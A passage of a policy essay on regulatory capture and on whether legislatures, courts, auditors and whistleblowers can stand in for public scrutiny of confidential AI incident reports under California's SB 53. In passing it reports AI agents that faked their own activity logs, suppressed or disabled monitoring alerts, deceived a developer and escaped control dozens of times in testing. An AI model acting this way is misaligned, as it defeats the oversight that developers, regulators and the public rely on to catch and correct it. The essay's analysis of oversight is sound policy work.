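But it lasts only if the agency is willing to retaliate, and capture makes officials less willing. Suppose 25 tons of sulphur are worth $1 million to the public. If officials get strict with an evading factory, the public then gains $1 million and the factory loses $2 million. Officials who care only about pollution will get strict, but those who give the factory's interests more than a third of the total weight won't, and a factory that knows this can evade every year.

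Ayres and Braithwaite don't think all such sympathy is harmful. When the two sides are stuck in hostility, officials who care somewhat about the factory's costs may stop enforcing pointless rules, and cooperation can begin. But the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that agencies took a more cooperative approach when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many of them from that industry. This finding could reflect either useful cooperation or capture. Agencies can rotate their inspectors or limit their discretion to prevent capture, but both measures also make useful cooperation harder.

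### Giving a third party the same file

Under tripartism, a public interest group, such as an environmental charity or a trade union, sees everything the regulator sees, joins the regulator's negotiations with the company and can take the company to court under the same law as the regulator. By the early 1990s, most Australian states had moved towards this for workplace safety, letting elected union representatives accompany inspectors and read their reports.

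This arrangement makes a corrupt bargain harder to keep because the regulator can no longer guarantee leniency. If officials ignore an evasion, the group will know and can sue, so the company has to win over the group as well. Suppose tolerated evasion saves the factory $1 million, and winning over any one party costs $400,000. Capturing the agency alone leaves a profit of $600,000. Adding one group cuts the profit to $200,000, and with two groups the factory loses $200,000. If even one activist can't be bought, the company loses everything it spent on the others.

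A company could still capture the group's leaders with donations or the promise of a job. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this, since members can vote out captured leaders and rival groups can try to replace them. Members can do this only if they know what their leaders agreed to, so the proposal gives every member access to the regulator's information, which in a group with thousands of members is close to publishing it. Sharing a file that recorded only that a model had deceived its developer in March would do little harm, but if the file included the commands that blinded the monitor, they would soon leak. If the group instead let only two vetted experts read the commands, the other members couldn't tell whether those two had grown as friendly with the company as the Cal OES reviewer had.

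A group can also be too hostile, for example by rejecting a sensible settlement because a court battle attracts donations. Ayres and Braithwaite blame this largely on exclusion. In their game, a group that can't see whether a company is cooperating does best by attacking it every time. The evidence on this is thin, and Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case "purely theoretical" in *Tripartism*. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where labor was more involved, but he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and bad enforcement may have caused the complaints.

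### Silicon Valley Bank's secret ratings

American bank examiners score each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 and send it warnings about its weaknesses. Federal rules generally forbid the examiners and the bank to reveal either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Reserve released many of these records in its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* because it decided that the public interest outweighed confidentiality. Outsiders could then compare what supervisors had known with what they had done.

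Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, three times the average for a bank its size, according to Reuters. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. In November 2021, they were worried enough about the bank's management to consider a downgrade. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that officials instead waived that year's rating while they gathered support for a downgrade. They sent three urgent warnings on 31 May 2022.

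The downgrade came in August 2022, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). That November, examiners discussed lowering the bank's score for market risk but planned to wait until early 2023 to tell the bank. They scheduled a full review of its exposure to interest rates for May. When the bank failed in March, its official score for liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, was still satisfactory.

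Secrecy also made a possible conflict of interest harder to remove. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised the bank. Officials considered removing him after they discussed the downgrade, but decided that doing so might reveal the confidential ratings and alert the market. Directors can't take part in supervision, and the inspector general's staff heard of no case in which the chief executive had influenced it.

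The records show more clearly that supervisors were lenient than that the bank had captured them. A witness told the House Oversight Committee in 2023 that supervisors knew the bank was breaking liquidity and risk management standards and didn't enforce them. But the inspector general also found too few examiners, too little experience with large banks and too much attention to procedures. According to KQED, the Fed blamed looser rules adopted in 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision in its own review. Publicity wasn't a sure remedy either. The bank's public accounts showed its bond losses, but depositors didn't rush to withdraw until March 2023.

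### The hidden device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration provides a better test, because it held the same reports before and after the public could read them. In 2000 it began letting makers of certain medical devices send it periodic spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions instead of filing each one in its public database. Larry Kessler, an FDA official, came up with the idea when about 15 of his colleagues were reading thousands of nearly identical reports a month. The FDA published the list of exempted devices at first but later stopped.

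In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through this "alternative summary reporting" since 2016. The FDA had exempted about 100 devices over the years, though deaths still had to go into the public database.

In 2016, companies publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. They reported nearly 10,000 malfunctions through a hidden FDA programme, so a surgeon searching the public database would have found fewer than one in a hundred of the reports. Douglas Kwazneski, who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, found nothing about the problem in the public database. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf,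 who ran the FDA in 2016, told reporters he had never heard of the programme.

The FDA answered that the programme covered well-known problems and let its staff review reports more efficiently and act when necessary. Shortly after the exposure, its commissioner had no immediate plans to release the reports, according to KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*. In June the agency released more than 6 million of them, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, and the programme ended. By then an advisory panel had recommended stricter safety requirements for staplers, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. The FDA tightened its oversight of staplers in 2021.

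The FDA could have acted much earlier. In 2004 Lori Brown, then an FDA official, wrote in a surgical journal that stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 reports through the programme in its first 28 months. The delay suggests that the agency acted because of public attention rather than its own data. Officials may have been overworked or inattentive rather than sympathetic to the companies, but the companies benefited either way. One industry consultant explained that a sales representative could show doctors only the public reports about a competing device.

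### Japan's nuclear regulator

The clearest official finding of capture comes from a commission that Japan's parliament set up after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the relationship between the regulator and the power companies "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'".

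The regulator, NISA, had told plant operators that they didn't need to consider a station blackout, which is a loss of the power needed to run a plant's safety systems, because a blackout was unlikely and other precautions existed. NISA then asked the operators to write the report justifying this decision. The tsunami of March 2011 caused such a blackout, and the reactors overheated. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of the arrangement because NISA didn't respond to several requests for it.

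NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA also failed to pass on measures that the United States had adopted after the attacks of September 2001. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

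The commission believed that many of these facts might never have come out without its investigation, which supports the view that secrecy protects a captured regulator. But it attributed the capture to a lack of expertise, and NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA would therefore have had reasons to be lenient even if the public had read every letter.

### Open capture and quiet correction

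Companies also capture agencies that work in public. George Stigler, the economist who did most to popularise capture theory, observed in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't allowed any new major American airlines since its creation in 1938. The board held public hearings and published its decisions, but few passengers had a reason to attend the hearings. If a rule is worth $100 million to an airline and costs 50 million passengers $2 each, only the airline has enough at stake to send a lawyer.

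Silicon Valley Bank also lobbied openly. In 2015 its chief executive asked the Senate in a public statement to raise the asset threshold above which banks faced stricter supervision. Congress raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018, though it let the Fed apply stricter rules to some smaller banks.

Defenders of secret supervision also argue that it gives a weak bank time to recover. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. The next day, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. If supervisors had published their warnings a year earlier, they might have caused the same run or forced the bank to act while it still had time.

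Citicorp, then the largest American banking company, fared better. In August 1991, days after a congressman publicly called it "technically insolvent", customers queued at its Hong Kong branches, although another bank's closure had already unsettled depositors there. Over the next few years, federal supervisors pressed Citicorp, mostly in private, to raise capital and cut costs, and it recovered. Such successes are hard to count because a bank that supervisors correct privately looks much like one that was never in danger.

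Fear of alarming people can also become an excuse. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was separate from NISA, began reviewing its disaster guidelines in 2006 to match new international standards. It worried that extra precautions would frighten residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe. It hadn't finished the review when the accident happened.

Disclosure can't cause a run on a frontier AI developer as it can on a bank, because the developer has no depositors. The closest equivalent is the risk of revealing an unfixed software flaw, which usually justifies only a delay in publishing.

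### The conditions for capture in AI oversight

AI oversight closely matches the conditions in the Australian study. A few officials will deal with a handful of companies in one industry, often with the same people each year. Cal OES is unlikely to have the FDA's excuse, though, because if it receives three incident reports in a year, its staff can read each one carefully.

Experts also move easily between the organisations involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) lists 18 writers and advisers and notes where some have since gone. One writer now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, while one adviser has joined OpenAI. Two more writers went to the funder Coefficient Giving, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. These moves show how small the field is. A reviewer who is hard on a developer may be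 criticising a former co-author or a future employer. The moves don't show that anyone softened a recommendation, and none of the notes describes an official leaving an agency for a company it oversaw.

Banning such moves would make it harder for agencies to hire people who understand frontier models, and an agency without them will depend more on the companies' explanations. The Japanese commission blamed capture partly on regulators who knew too little. A waiting period before officials join a company they have overseen would be a reasonable compromise, although California's legislature dropped a similar rule for AI auditors from AB 1405.

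Smaller laboratories worry that the largest developers will shape the rules in private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the unpublished federal framework, which officials showed to only a few companies, covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing said that neither term was clearly defined. The framework apparently leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Some companies that make these models fear that customers will prefer rival models that appear to have government approval. Others said that companies outside the framework face fewer obstacles and might catch up faster. So far this is good evidence that access was unequal, but not that the large companies shaped the terms in their favour.

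Other events of 2026 don't look much like capture. Federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its best product in June. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want stricter reporting, doubted that the law covered the Hugging Face break-in, so Cal OES's decision on it may not have been as lenient as it seems.

California could try tripartism on a small scale by letting two outside groups read each incident report and question Cal OES about its response. METR has the expertise, but it depends on developers for access to their models, so at least one of the groups should have no such ties. More simply, Cal OES could publish whether it asked the company any questions, ordered a test or closed the case without doing either. An entry such as "one report received, no questions asked" would show how Cal OES responded while revealing little about which company filed the report.

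## Whether legislatures, courts and inspectors general can replace public scrutiny

Cal OES doesn't have to publish what it does with an incident report. If its reviewer closed the log-tampering case too soon, someone else in government would have to catch the mistake. Defenders of confidential reporting reply that legislators can question officials, judges can order them to release documents, and auditors can read their files. The table shows what each could do about a report like this one.

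| Overseer | What it may see | What it can compel | How it learns there is something to ask about | Whether it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California legislature | Incident reports, if Cal OES shares them; yearly totals | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | News and briefings | Mostly yes |
| Judge in a records lawsuit | The disputed document, in private | Release, unless an exemption applies | Someone requests the document, then sues | Through a ruling |
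| State attorney general | Incident reports, employees' reports and records from its own investigations | Documents and sworn answers | News, tips and Cal OES | Yes, by suing |
| California State Auditor | Nearly all of Cal OES's files | The agency's records | Usually a request from legislators | Yes, without confidential details |
| Federal inspector general | Nearly all of one agency's files | Agency records, and company documents by subpoena | Tips, or its own choice of audit | Usually, with redactions |

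These overseers have considerable formal powers. Their main weakness is in the fourth column, because most of them don't investigate until someone gives them a reason to.

### The August hearing in Sacramento

On 10 August 2026, two California State Assembly committees held a joint hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity, which they had scheduled before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether the reporting portal had received anything.

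Snow didn't answer yes or no, though doing so would have revealed no company's secrets. He said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's incident hadn't met the threshold. Bauer-Kahan then asked whether the state could learn enough about cyber threats with a threshold that high, and nobody returned to her first question. More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, the legislators still didn't know whether the state had received any reports.

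Snow acknowledged that the recent incidents had come to light through voluntary public disclosure. Bauer-Kahan thought OpenAI's forthcoming public report would probably help the state more than anything it would get under SB 53. Kyla Guru of Anthropic confirmed that OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. The review found three intrusions.

The legislators had stronger powers than they used. California's legislative committees can issue subpoenas, as a state Senate committee did to the energy company Enron in 2001. The hearing had to finish before the day's floor session, and the chair, Jacqui Irwin, repeatedly cut discussion short. Members also depended on the companies for expertise. Irwin said she kept up with developments partly through regular briefings from company representatives.

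The background paper for the hearing, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also gave members an incomplete description of reportable incidents. It described them as those "resulting in death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in damages" and left out deception, the only category that covers events before they cause harm. Two weeks later the outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local noted. A member who knew about the deception category could have asked Snow why it didn't apply. He might have had a good answer, since the category also requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

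Cal OES's first yearly summary is due in January 2027, and legislators may learn from it how many incidents the agency has reviewed. The summary doesn't have to cover internal-use filings, so legislators may still not know whether the largest developers are sending them.

Outsiders have been able to check compliance with SB 53's public disclosure requirements more precisely. In its published framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project searched the documents OpenAI had published with its latest models and found no tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleged at least three violations of the law and that OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. Because the documents are public, anyone can use them to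 judge the dispute.

### Congress and briefings for the few

Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the break-in, "to little avail". An individual member can't compel a company to produce anything. Committees issue subpoenas, and the majority party normally controls the committees, so a member of the minority can do little more than write letters, as Khanna did about CAISI.

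Even members of Congress who receive secret information may be unable to use it. Federal law lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. After September 2001, the Bush administration briefed a similarly small group about a warrantless surveillance programme. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of that group, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without staff or lawyers, whom the secrecy rules barred him from consulting. The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

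At an open hearing ten years after Rockefeller's letter, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew about the bulk collection of telephone records but couldn't contradict him in public.

Members of Congress can make secrets public. The Constitution protects what they say in legislative proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate can also vote to release classified information over the president's objection, but it has never used that procedure. A member who acts alone risks losing a committee seat and access to later briefings.

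If Cal OES described the log-tampering report to four legislative leaders but barred them from consulting engineers, it could truthfully say it had informed the legislature, even though none of the four could tell whether the repair worked.

### What the Church Committee found

The strongest example of a legislature uncovering secrets is the Senate committee, led by Frank Church, that investigated the American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It had about 150 staff, interviewed some 800 witnesses and examined about 110,000 documents. It discovered, among other things, that three telegraph companies had been secretly giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams since 1945. President Ford's administration objected to publication, but the committee voted for it, and Church disclosed the programme in November 1975.

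The telegraph companies had handed over information in confidence, and neither they nor the officials had any reason to tell anyone. The committee's work led to permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and to a 1978 law requiring court approval for much national security surveillance.

Critics of secrecy can draw the opposite lesson, because the arrangement had lasted for 30 years. Congress had members responsible for overseeing intelligence throughout that period, but some preferred not to know. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said in 1956 that the CIA was willing to talk, but that he would rather not have information on some subjects.

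Press reports, not a confidential report to Congress, prompted the Church Committee's investigation. In 1971, activists stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers. In December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up the committee the next month. The senators then used subpoenas to uncover far more than journalists could have.

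### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved more than 33,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told Congress that these figures made the court look more compliant than it was. He said that over three months in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially during the court's review.

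The court could be strict when it knew the facts. In January 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been checking new telephone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 (about 11%) met the court's standard of suspicion. Walton responded by restricting the programme, and for several months the NSA generally needed the court's approval for each number it searched.

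But the violations had gone on since 2006, and the court found out only because the government reported them. Walton later told *The Washington Post* that the court couldn't investigate breaches of its orders and had to rely on what the government told it. The court had also accepted the broad reading of "relevant" that an ordinary appeals court rejected in 2015 after hearing both sides. Congress then changed the procedure so that the surveillance court must normally appoint an outside lawyer or expert when a case raises a significant new legal question, and the government must review the court's major opinions for release.

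### Suing for a document

In a public records lawsuit both sides appear in court, but only one has read the documents. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, a typical case has four steps:

1. An agency refuses a request or misses its deadline, and the requester sues.
2. The agency lists the documents it is withholding and explains which exemption covers each. The government's list of 30 AI framework records in Protect Democracy's case is an example.
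3. The requester uses the list to argue that an exemption doesn't fit.
4. The judge may read the documents privately, then orders release of all, some or none of them.

In 1974, Congress gave judges clear authority to inspect classified documents. Judges don't always use it, and they seldom overrule officials about what would harm national security. But even a list of the documents can be revealing. Nobody outside the government and the companies knew that 28 of the framework records concerned trusted partners until officials had to account for them.

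This process would do little to help someone seeking the log-tampering report from Cal OES. A California judge could read the report in private, but would only need to confirm that it was a critical safety incident report. If it was, SB 53's exemption would apply, regardless of how much the public might learn from it.

The federal government can also use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began after a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilians who died sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, though no judge had read the report. In 2000 a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and contained very little about the secret equipment.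 The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have been protecting details of the aircraft itself.

Only the federal government can invoke this privilege, so neither Cal OES nor a developer could use it to hide an incident report. But federal officials could intervene in a state case that depended on classified tests of a model.

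### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had endangered the public and misled it about its safety practices. He relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, both far older than SB 53. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It also said that it had published detailed reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

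Prosecutors started from press coverage. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI, citing articles from Reuters and Tom's Hardware in a letter sent out by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September.

During that investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. An official with legal powers thus learned of more than 50 incidents that outsiders could not have counted, and the public then learned the total because he sued.

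The state still doesn't know much about those incidents. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes the state's claim that OpenAI wouldn't describe "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

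If the case goes ahead, Bonta should get more information through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and let the other side question witnesses under oath. A judge can punish a side that refuses. Bonta could seek the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers used, records of the warning its staff missed in May, and an account of each of the 80 incidents.

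The public might see only part of what a lawsuit uncovers. Judges often issue protective orders that keep trade secrets between the parties, and documents that nobody files with the court usually stay private. Filed documents are open unless the judge finds a strong enough reason to seal them. The case could also settle before either side files much, though a settlement can require disclosure. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry required the companies to make tens of millions of pages of internal documents public.

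For OpenAI, the documents and court orders could matter more than the penalties. Bonta wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000. The figure could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

One passage of the complaint resembles the log-tampering case. Boone reported that, according to Bonta, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public can't find out whether OpenAI also filed a report with Cal OES.

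### Inspectors general and state auditors

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Under a 1978 law, most federal inspectors general can read nearly all their agency's records, subpoena documents from companies and publish their findings. They can also check a sample of ordinary files without waiting for a scandal.

In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to the surveillance court to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The inspector general then checked 29 other applications against their supporting files. The FBI couldn't find the files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or claims without proper support. The court had approved all of them, because judges normally saw the applications and not the files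 behind them. A legislature that read only Cal OES's summaries, and not the developers' reports, would be in the same position.

A president can remove inspectors general. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including the Defense Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not order their reinstatement, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The heads of several departments, including Defense, can also stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress.

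Cal OES has no inspector general. The nearest equivalent is the California State Auditor, who is independent of the agency, can read confidential records and publishes reports. The auditor criticised Cal OES in 2019 over its planning for vulnerable residents in natural disasters. The auditor starts most audits at the request of a legislative committee, and SB 53 doesn't require any. Bauer-Kahan or a colleague could ask for an audit of how many AI filings Cal OES has received and what it did with each. The auditor would probably need to hire AI specialists to judge whether those responses were adequate.

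### Who may blow the whistle under SB 53

An overseer who doesn't know what to ask may learn it from an employee. SB 53 gives employees two kinds of protection from retaliation, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes in detail.

Any employee can tell a government agency or a manager about a suspected violation of the law, including a company's failure to report a critical safety incident. If the company's lawyers decided not to report the altered logs, an engineer who reasonably believed that the incident qualified could tell the attorney general.

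Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear how many people that includes. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so a threat to 50 lives is too small. Covered employees can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Neither this protection nor the one for reporting violations of the law covers telling a journalist.

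Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the company's response to their reports. If a company retaliates, the state can fine it up to $10,000, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. An employee can also sue, and the company must then prove it had legitimate reasons for its actions. But the law's many qualifications are likely to make such cases long and expensive, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

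Early drafts protected contractors, board members and every employee who reported such dangers. Amendments in early September 2025, days before the final vote, removed protection for most of these people. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that protecting too many people would increase the risk of someone using the law unfairly to expose trade secrets.

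SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before it causes harm, so the newspaper also overstated the problem when it concluded that the law gives no protection until harm occurs. The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend, because AI companies often use them to test models, and a contractor might be the first to notice that a model had edited its logs.

The bill changed in other ways at the end. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the ways in which the authors had narrowed it. They had moved assessments of in-house use from public disclosure to confidential filing, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and taken contractors out of the whistleblower rules. **The legislature thus hid the assessments from the public while weakening two of the checks that might have replaced public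 scrutiny.**

When the San Francisco Public Press asked for records showing who had influenced the changes, the Senate Rules Committee released letters from outside groups but disclosed no direct communications with the bill's author. The committee cited an exemption that allowed, but did not require, it to withhold them.

### When oversight behind closed doors has worked

Overseers first need independence, because they must be willing to embarrass the people they oversee. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta could sue over an incident that the governor's emergency office had said OpenAI didn't have to report. An inspector whom the governor could fire might have hesitated.

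Technical staff allow an overseer to question an expert's answer. Church's committee had investigators who could work through the agencies' files, while Rockefeller had to judge a surveillance programme alone. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to explain technical subjects to members until it stopped funding the office in 1995. California's committees could borrow specialists from a national laboratory. One from Lawrence Livermore testified at the August hearing, but mainly about models whose weights anyone can download.

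Automatic reporting means overseers don't have to rely on a leak or on happening to ask the right question. For example, the inspector general reviewed Silicon Valley Bank because federal law requires a review whenever a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. Nobody first had to suspect the supervisors of leniency. Under a similar rule for AI, the State Auditor could receive every incident report that Cal OES closes without questioning the company.

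The overseer also needs the power to publish or declassify what it finds. Church's committee could vote to reveal the telegram programme, but Wyden could only hint at the telephone records. SB 53 lets Cal OES give incident reports to the legislature but sets no procedure for making them public. A clearer law could let a committee vote to release part of a report after hearing objections from the developer and Cal OES. In the log-tampering case, the committee could publish the reviewer's decision and keep the commands secret.
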